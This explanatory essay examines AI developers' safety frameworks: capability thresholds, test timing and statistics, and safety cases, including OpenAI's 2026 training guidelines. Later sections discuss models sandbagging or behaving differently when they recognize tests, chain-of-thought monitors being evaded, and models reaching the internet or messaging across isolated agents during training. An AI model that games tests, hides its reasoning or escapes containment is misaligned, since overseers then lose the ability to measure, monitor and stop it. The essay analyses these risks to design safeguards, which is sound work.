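Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into numbered levels. From October 2024, each AI Safety Level was a set of protections, and a separate capability threshold determined when a model needed the next set. Under version 2.2, all models began at level 2, with security that would stop most opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from non-state attackers.

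A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic compared what such people, given funding and up to a year, could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed level 3 security and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Two further thresholds corresponded to level 4, which Anthropic had not defined.

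With numbered levels, engineers knew what to build and outsiders could easily follow Anthropic's progress. But the levels also committed Anthropic to lists of controls for models it had not yet seen. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and uses the levels only to describe its present safeguards. For future models, its policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about safety.

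The current policy has four thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so an unchanged model could cross it when the company gives it more access.

### Three definitions of a dangerous cyber model

The differences are easiest to see for a single threat.

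| Company and level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before external release; protection of the weights against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states |
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
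| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, policy 2.2 | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Continued study, with no threshold |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyber |

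Suppose a model can break into ordinary company networks by itself but fails against well-defended critical systems. OpenAI would rate it High. Google's rating would depend on an estimate of how much harm attackers would do with the model, taking into account how well defenders could respond. Google calls its threshold a capability level, but it works more like a risk threshold without a number. OpenAI's definitions are easier to test, although experts could still disagree about what "reasonably" well defended means.

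Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required only further study of the model. The company thought defenders might benefit enough from the same abilities to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. That doubt was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now that OpenAI has judged its Astra model to be Critical for cyber. Anthropic does assess cyber risks in a separate compliance framework, using tiers of model capability, so its main policy alone gives an incomplete picture.

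All three companies leave out how much a model would help an expert, state-backed group carry out cyberattacks. The Forum notes that cyber thresholds generally concern low-skilled attackers and rarely address such groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

### Putting a number on accepted risk

The blackout example can illustrate a numerical risk threshold. Suppose criminal groups make two attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If a model raises the chance of success to 1 percent, the expected number rises to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, an increase of 0.018. If the company has decided to accept an increase of at most 0.001, its safeguards must remove 0.017 of the 0.018, or about 94 percent.

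In general, if there are *n* attempts a year, the chance of success rises from *p* to *q*, and the company accepts an increase of *a*, the safeguards must remove a share of 1 − *a* / (*n*(*q* − *p*)). In the table, only one guess changes at a time.

| Change | Increase without safeguards | Share to remove | Share that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| One attempt a year | 0.009 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
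| Four attempts a year | 0.036 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Chance without the model is 0.5% | 0.010 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Chance with the model is 0.3% | 0.004 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Chance with the model is 5% | 0.098 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Accepted increase is 0.0001 | 0.018 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The last column is more informative because it shows that going from 94.4 to 97.2 percent, which looks like a small improvement, requires the safeguards to let through half as much. Differences in the guesses also compound. With one attempt a year and a 0.3 percent chance, the safeguards need to remove only half of the added risk, but with four attempts and a 5 percent chance, they need to remove 99.5 percent. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and safeguards that were just good enough under the first set of guesses would let through about a hundred times too much under the second.

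The same calculation shows where a capability threshold should go. If there are two attempts a year and drafters accept an increase of 0.001 successes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds can rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent before safeguards are necessary. In the example, the chance of crossing between the networks would then rise from 2 to 3 percent. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect so small a difference reliably, but only about 50 to distinguish 2 from 20 percent. Drafters will usually have to choose a threshold that testers can detect, and require safeguards well before a model reaches it.

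Small improvements matter more when the attacker is already skilled. If a state-backed team makes one attempt a year and a model raises its chance of success from 20 to 22 percent, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.02 a year, slightly more than the increase from the criminals' tenfold improvement.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these guesses. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's old one used those of 2023, and Google's misuse levels use a world without generative AI. But when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether similar models with weak safeguards are already on the market. If one is, the criminals' chance is already 1 percent, so the new model adds nothing and needs no safeguards under this calculation. One company can reasonably count only the risk it adds,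 but if every company does so, the total risk can grow greatly without any of them exceeding its limit.

### Thresholds that nobody can apply with confidence

By February 2026, the ambiguity Anthropic had found in its biology threshold extended to its threshold for AI research. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened that case.

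Some thresholds are hard to apply because their wording is ambiguous, which better tests would not fix. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 included a threshold for AI that compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified the pace. In July it addressed the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. A model could still cross the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

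One response is to act at a lower level of certainty or danger, as Google does with its alert thresholds and tracked levels. But a tracked level must be defined as clearly as a critical level, or the company will have two disputed levels instead of one. Google also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, where one would now be especially useful.

A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can also act as if it has. In 2025, Anthropic decided to apply its level 3 protections to its most advanced model even though it had not determined that the model needed them, in part because it wanted to start improving them early. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, so caution gained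 the company more than three weeks. This approach works well when the response is a filter that does the company little harm if it proves unnecessary. A false alarm does far more harm when the response is a halt, which gives the company a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

An explicit risk threshold would divide one vague judgment into several guesses that outsiders could challenge separately, though it would not remove the uncertainty either, as the range from 50 to 99.5 percent shows. A security expert might know that an estimate of four attempts a year is too low without having an opinion on what "severe" means. Google has not set such a threshold. It describes reducing risk to an "acceptable level" and balancing safety with innovation, but gives no figure for either. A company that published its guesses and the increase in risk it accepts would invite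 criticism, some of it unfair, but it would find out which guesses were wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI are moving toward case-by-case argument, in which the developer has to show that a particular model or training run is safe enough. This suits abilities that nobody can define well beforehand. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, since a developer that crosses a threshold has to write an argument instead of automatically stopping. The risk is that a company will find its own arguments convincing. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should decide.

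A company that relies on safety arguments still needs thresholds to determine when an argument is required. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run makes the run the trigger, which leaves much less to dispute. Somebody would still have to define "frontier", but a limit on effective compute might be good enough.

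## Deciding when to test and how to read the results

A company with well-drafted thresholds can still miss a dangerous model if it tests at the wrong time or misreads the results. Timing is the easier problem because the framework's drafters can largely decide in advance when to test.

### Where to put the checkpoints

The most demanding schedule was in an early draft, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which promised tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. Most companies choose a few fixed points instead, and these vary considerably among the clauses METR collected for its comparison.

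| Checkpoint | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Anthropic, 2023: an internal forecast of the model's abilities | Surprises, since there is no model to test yet |
| At intervals of compute | OpenAI, 2023: every doubling | Gains from better tools and prompts, which take little computing |
| At intervals of time | Naver: every three months | Fast progress between two dates |
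| Before internal deployment | OpenAI, 2025: internal agents that substantially extend the frontier | Theft or misbehavior during training |
| Before release | Google DeepMind, 2025: the first external deployment of a new model | Everything the model did inside the company first |
| After changes that add ability | Amazon: before major updates to a deployed model | Many small changes, and improvements by users |

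A forecast of a model's capabilities is weak evidence, but it is the only check possible before training produces weights that could be stolen. Anthropic said in 2023 that its forecasts were not hard commitments. Tests during training may underrate a model because it has not yet had the fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) that makes it useful. Anthropic promised to fine-tune partly trained models for testing, and relied on a safety margin to cover any remaining underestimate.

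Most frameworks should strengthen the checkpoint at internal deployment. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analyzed. The analysis is useful to outsiders, but the clause only requires reporting and doesn't create a checkpoint, because the model is already in use by then.

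Models still need testing after release. In its comments on OpenAI's draft, SaferAI expected that within a year of a model's release, people would probably have found better ways of getting results from it than any its testers had tried.

### Intervals of compute

Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the same model without its newer methods. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic proposed tracking it through measures such as how well a model predicts a set of test text. A developer can plot the prediction error of its older models against the computing power used to train them, then extend the curve to estimate how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

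If effective compute rises by a factor *R* and the company tests at every *k*-fold increase, the number of checkpoints is log *R* / log *k*, rounded down. For a 16-fold rise, OpenAI's 2023 rule of testing at every doubling gives four checkpoints, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the starting point. Anthropic's 2023 rule of testing at every fourfold increase gives two, at 4 and 16. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's interval, citing evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A change in the risk could therefore occur within a threefold increase, and a company that tested at every fourfold increase might see it only afterwards.

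Anthropic intended its tests to include a safety margin, triggering at a level of ability that a model would reach with about a sixth of the compute it would need to become dangerous. Suppose the warning level is at 10^25 operations and the danger level is at 6 × 10^25. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below the warning level, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase in compute, just below 4 × 10^25. Compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the danger level, while the testers work. Testing at every doubling of compute would leave a factor of 3.

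The sixfold margin is a good design if somebody can measure it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and thought the risk minimal. A drafter who cannot show how an ability grows with compute should probably test at shorter intervals and not rely on the margin.

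How well a model predicts text is also only an indirect measure of how much it could help with a weapon. By 2025, Anthropic was applying the fourfold rule to automated tests in the dangerous areas themselves. It added a second trigger for testing, which was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. It measured these improvements by elapsed time because it had no better metric.

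### Intervals of time

Anthropic's original testing interval was three months. The company missed it once, by three days, and then doubled it to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It had reason to worry about quality, because the review that reported the missed deadline also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. But AI now advances much more in six months than it did in 2024.

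METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months.

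| Time between tests | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), AI time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. A clause requiring tests every six months allowed slightly less than one doubling between tests during that period, but the same clause now allows horizons to triple.

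The growth rate of time horizons seems to be better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 10 percent also holds for the November figure, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months.

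However, a threefold increase doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Drafters also can't use a software measure to tell how quickly models are improving at biology.

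Drafters can still make the interval between tests depend on the pace of progress. A clause could require a full test whenever the current trend implies a doubling since the last test, with a maximum interval of, say, six months in case the trend slows or nobody can measure it. At November's rate, the next test would be due after 3.6 months.

### Inside a dangerous-capability test

Testers cannot let a model try to release a pathogen or spread across the internet, so they use substitute tasks. Anthropic's 2023 plan for testing whether a model could replicate itself is a fairly complete example. The tasks were to be simpler steps toward replication, each taking a competent expert two to eight hours. If a task appeared in the training data, the testers would replace it, because the model might have memorized the answer.

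Testers then have to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. A refusal shows only that the model has been trained to refuse, so Anthropic planned to test a version trained to be helpful and practiced in using a computer, with the best prompts and tools it knew of. In its draft, OpenAI went further in one respect by promising to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, which it called the "worst known case". How much effort is needed depends on the attacker. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, and it required testing with enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do.

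Evaluators can use human performance as a scale for reading a model's results. The time people take on a task shows how hard it is, and a trial comparing people with and without the model shows how much the model helps them. A model that does badly alone may still greatly help a patient amateur, and one that scores well may only be answering questions whose answers are in any textbook.

Finally, the testers need a pass mark with some margin. Anthropic would count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that developers can probably improve a 10 percent success rate a great deal. The model would meet the threshold by passing half the tasks. Ten attempts are rather few. A model that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten, so the testers would miss about a third of such tasks. With thirty attempts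 they would miss about 4 percent.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, at least sometimes. Even many failures can't show that it lacks the ability, because they only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds.

Suppose a model fails all 60 trials of a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 4.9 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 5 percent. For *n* trials without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

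| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that someone with that rate succeeds within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even if all 60 test attempts fail, an attacker who can try 20 times and recognize a success might still have better than even odds of succeeding at least once. This estimate also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what an attacker would attempt. Testers who make ten attempts at each of six tasks learn little about a seventh task.

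Weak elicitation does more damage, because the bound applies only to the model as the testers set it up. If a poor set-up lets the model succeed only once in a thousand attempts, when better prompts and tools would raise this to one in five, the testers will see no successes in 60 trials 94 percent of the time. They will then report a limit of 5 percent, a quarter of the rate a skilled attacker would get. More trials make the report more misleading. With 600, there is still a 55 percent chance of no successes, and the reported limit would then be 0.5 percent. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. That is correct, but a lower bound doesn't much help a company trying to show that a model is safe.

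Companies usually test something easier than the dangerous act. If a model cannot do the easier version even with good elicitation, it probably cannot do the harder one. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could not do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours was below both thresholds for automated AI research. Once a model passes the easier test, that test can rule out almost nothing, and the company has to test for the dangerous ability itself.

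### Claude Opus 4 and the default for unclear results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) in May 2025 as a precaution, because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for giving weapons help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. The company therefore decided to have stronger protections ready for its next, most advanced model.

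Much of the public discussion concerned one trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that the internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the highest acceptable ratio. If the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent, the ratio would have reached 2.8, and with so few people in a group, a difference of that size could easily be luck. Anthropic considered the result too close to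 rule out that the threshold had been reached.

Other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside experts told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But Anthropic also reported, in findings quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, and that it was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks. Even with a written plan, an attacker would still have much to do to produce a working weapon. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examine whether such tests measure what an amateur could really do.

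Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold and, if it could not, to act as though the model had reached it. Without that default, all this evidence could have been used to argue for either decision. Because the company could not show that the threshold was unlikely to be reached, the policy seems to have required the cautious decision, although Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes it as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic likewise said the company made the choice because it was not sure it could rule out the risk.

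Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group in the trial, and the company ruled out the need for ASL-3. This is some evidence that tests can still clear weaker models under a cautious default.

Preparation made the rule easier to apply, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. Anthropic had started on the safeguards before it had the result, so an unclear result did not have to delay the launch. The policy also required the company to check that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, so it could not assume that ASL-3 was enough for any degree of danger. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it did not say what evidence would be enough. A better clause would set that standard in advance, along with a date for the follow-up.

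The same default became harder to maintain in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded, with some hesitation, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company did not want to rely on that judgment alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The policy would have required a similar document if the model had crossed the threshold, so in practice Anthropic accepted part of the consequence without declaring that the threshold had been crossed. The result was reasonable, but an outsider would have found it hard to predict from the policy's text.

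### Tests that the strongest models have outgrown

A test cannot distinguish between models that all get nearly everything right. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons had taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Cotra, who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At November's pace of progress, the two ends of that interval are about 13 months apart. A company with a threshold at 24 hours could not have told from this test whether the model was above or below it.

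METR has since added harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, but Kinniment and colleagues still find that models' abilities are getting harder to measure. Long tasks are expensive to build and to try out on people. If the horizons of a developer's models double every few months, each new set of tasks will soon be too easy.

Anthropic has responded by relying less on individual tests. Its current policy does not schedule testing by increases in compute. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed in this way. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of that model's system card, describes a shift from deciding whether a model has crossed particular thresholds toward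 judging its overall risk.

Developers now replace some testing with comparisons to earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. G42 has a similar rule for models that score below another developer's model, if the other model is definitely under the threshold. This saves a lot of testing, but small increases in capability can add up. If a company follows a fully assessed model with five releases, each 30 percent more capable than the one before by some measure, the fifth is 3.7 times as capable as the assessed model. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that was fully assessed, and a brief analysis in a system card should not count as a full assessment.

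Another response is to look at what AI is doing inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for it. This kind of assessment bears more directly on the danger than any set of software tasks, but it is much harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

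### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would in use. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual, or hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommended standard for misaligned AI, partly because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic is stating an expectation rather than a measured result, but a company would not cast doubt on its own tests without good reason.

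Testers see the same 60 failures whether or not a model recognizes some of the trials as tests and fails them deliberately. If it does this on 20 trials, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit on its success rate rises from 4.9 to 7.2 percent. If it does this on all 60, the failures put no limit on its ability.

A company can also make the problem worse by accident. SaferAI described a developer that reaches a threshold, goes back to an earlier point in training, changes something and tries again until the model passes. This may select for models that do worse in tests than in use, including deceptive ones. A framework should therefore require the company to record every failed version and to keep some tests that it never uses to guide training.

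Frameworks have only begun to deal with misleading test results. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to minimize both weak elicitation (failing to bring out a model's full capabilities) and deception by the model during tests. Anthropic plans to regularly assess its models' tendencies, using studies of their internal workings and deliberate attempts to defeat its own auditing methods. It recommends that developers of models that can automate research consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

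None of these clauses covers the case where testers suspect that a model has recognized a test. A framework can extend its default for unclear results to this case. Successes in that test would still count as evidence that the model has the ability, but the company could not use the failures to rule the ability out.

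## Writing the safety case for the next step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular step is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer writes it before a major decision, and someone else reviews it before it goes to whoever decides. Test results alone seldom show that the developer can safely take the next step, especially if the model may have recognized the tests as tests. The developer has to combine those results with other evidence, such as how well it has isolated the model and how quickly staff would notice misbehavior.

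### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example is a large model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective, or top claim, is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The paper splits this argument into smaller claims about specific dangerous abilities. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on what level of ability would be dangerous, and a report from outside testers who attacked the system.

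The scope describes the system, its setting, and the assumptions the case depends on. The example case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses about a tenth as much computing power as pretraining. If the model goes beyond these allowances, the case is void and the developer has to write a new one.

Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer has to show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are where they are.

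Safety cases come from older industries. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems as a whole. Safety cases are now common in aviation and nuclear power, and nuclear regulators often have to approve one before they license a facility. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as "defensible" arguments. This is a good standard for a drafter, whose argument should survive questions from someone looking for flaws.

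The writer also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that if the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it cannot control. For a training run, the boundary should include every internal service the model can reach. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how, before the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI's models used one such service to pass messages between agents that the company had meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through it.

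### A case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to start six weeks of reinforcement learning on its strongest model. The run will take place on one computer cluster with no internet connection and will stay within a stated limit on computing power. The company's top claim is that the model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting into an outside system during the run and operating there for more than 30 minutes. This claim does not cover theft of the weights, use by staff or release, which each need their own argument.

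The company relies on four layers of protection.

| Layer | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Even at the end of the run, the model could not break out of a well-secured environment | Tests of the current model and a forecast of what the run will add | A test during the run gives a score above the forecast |
| Disposition | The model will not try to break out | Alignment tests, and a search for training tasks that reward cheating | The model behaves differently when it seems to recognize a test |
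| Containment | The environment has no way out that the model could find | Several weeks of attack by an outside team | Somebody finds a new flaw, or engineers change the environment |
| Monitoring | Staff would notice an escape and stop it within 30 minutes | Drills with staged escapes | An alert goes unanswered, or a drill takes too long |

The ability claim will probably fail first, because the run is meant to make the model more capable. The company should therefore test the model during the run as well as before it.

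The company does not have to prove every sub-claim, because the model can operate outside for more than 30 minutes only if all four are false. Suppose the reviewers estimate a 50 percent chance that the ability claim is false, 10 percent for disposition, 4 percent for containment and 10 percent for monitoring. If the four are independent, the chance that all are false is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, which is well within the limit.

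### Layers that share a weakness

Suppose, however, that the alignment tests and the monitoring both depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model whose bad intentions do not appear in that reasoning would pass the tests, and the monitors would probably miss it too, so the chance that monitoring fails might be 80 percent instead of 10. The model might also have failed the ability tests on purpose, in which case the ability claim would almost certainly be false.

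| Assumption | Ability fails | Disposition fails | Containment fails | Monitoring fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers are independent | 50% | 10% | 4% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Disposition and monitoring share a weakness | 50% | 10% | 4% | 80% | 1 in 625 |
| The ability tests share it too | 100% | 10% | 4% | 80% | About 1 in 310 |

The run meets the limit only if the layers are independent, even though each layer could have the same average reliability in all three rows. In the second row, monitoring removes only a fifth of the risk that the other layers leave, but it would remove nine-tenths if it were independent of them.

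This weakness may well be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarizes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and lists among its main points that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming steadily less effective. OpenAI now assesses how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release.

A safety case should list what each layer depends on, and reviewers should ask how likely a layer is to fail given that another already has. The company can also add a layer that depends on something else. For example, an automatic stop that responds to any internet connection works even if the model's reasoning reveals nothing. The same concern applies to the evidence for containment. OpenAI uses groups of its own strongest models to attack its research environments. This is a sensible way to find flaws quickly, but a misaligned model might not report every flaw it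 finds, so people or models from another developer should attack the environment too.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning and included guidelines on what it should contain. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. A company needs a safety case before starting a run and again before continuing it, and the case has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

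For alignment, the training team reviews its data and scoring, uses AI agents to repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and tracks whether the model changes its behavior when it recognizes a test. For containment, the company builds several layers of protection and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It also keeps tamper-proof records of what its models do in training, tests and internal use. The monitoring must be sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

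The approval process has five parts:

1. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
2. The training team has to answer the dissent.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
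5. If somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all the runs concerned.

The leaders of a run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find out how the training produced the behavior, and staff can request the raw records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and, when the investigation ends, publishes its findings and the changes it has made.

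*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, also includes a requirement that a company be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring another model's work. Without this tracing, one model's faults could spread to others whose own safety cases look sound.

The individual vetoes are worth copying. If each of three reviewers has a 70 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 97 percent of the time. Under a majority vote, the flaw would stop the run only 78 percent of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller because colleagues who read the same document tend to miss the same things.

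The automatic pause applies only to unanswered alerts, which limits its protection. On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. The automatic pause would probably not have helped, because someone had responded to the alert. OpenAI's August rule has the better default, since teams should pause unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but it relies on people to start the pause. A drafter could combine the two by making that pause automatic.

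### What was in force and what was an aim

OpenAI presented the guidelines as early recommendations that it was putting into practice and expected to revise over the following weeks. In September, they were not yet rules that bound every run. Some related measures were already in place, including two that Lehane (2026) reported for OpenAI's Astra model on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

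| Measure | Status on September 28, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold | Company policy since April 2025 |
| Pausing within 30 minutes unless the most serious kind of alert proves false | Expected of teams since August |
| Monitoring of everything Astra does, including its chain of thought | In place |
| Alignment tests before wider internal use of Astra | In place and mandatory |
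| Dissent reports, vetoes, automatic pauses, performance reviews and published findings | Recommended, with the company starting to apply them |
| A framework to codify these practices | In preparation |
| Documentation that meets the full standard of a safety case | A long-term aim |

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. So a company could follow the guidelines fully and still not have what a nuclear regulator would call a safety case. Anyone checking OpenAI's compliance should ask for the dissent report and the training team's answer, because it is possible to establish whether those documents exist for a given run.

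### OpenAI's requirements at each stage

By November 18, OpenAI had published an account of its safeguards that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or withhold the release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
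|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters against misuse, and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment, filters against misuse, and investigation afterwards |

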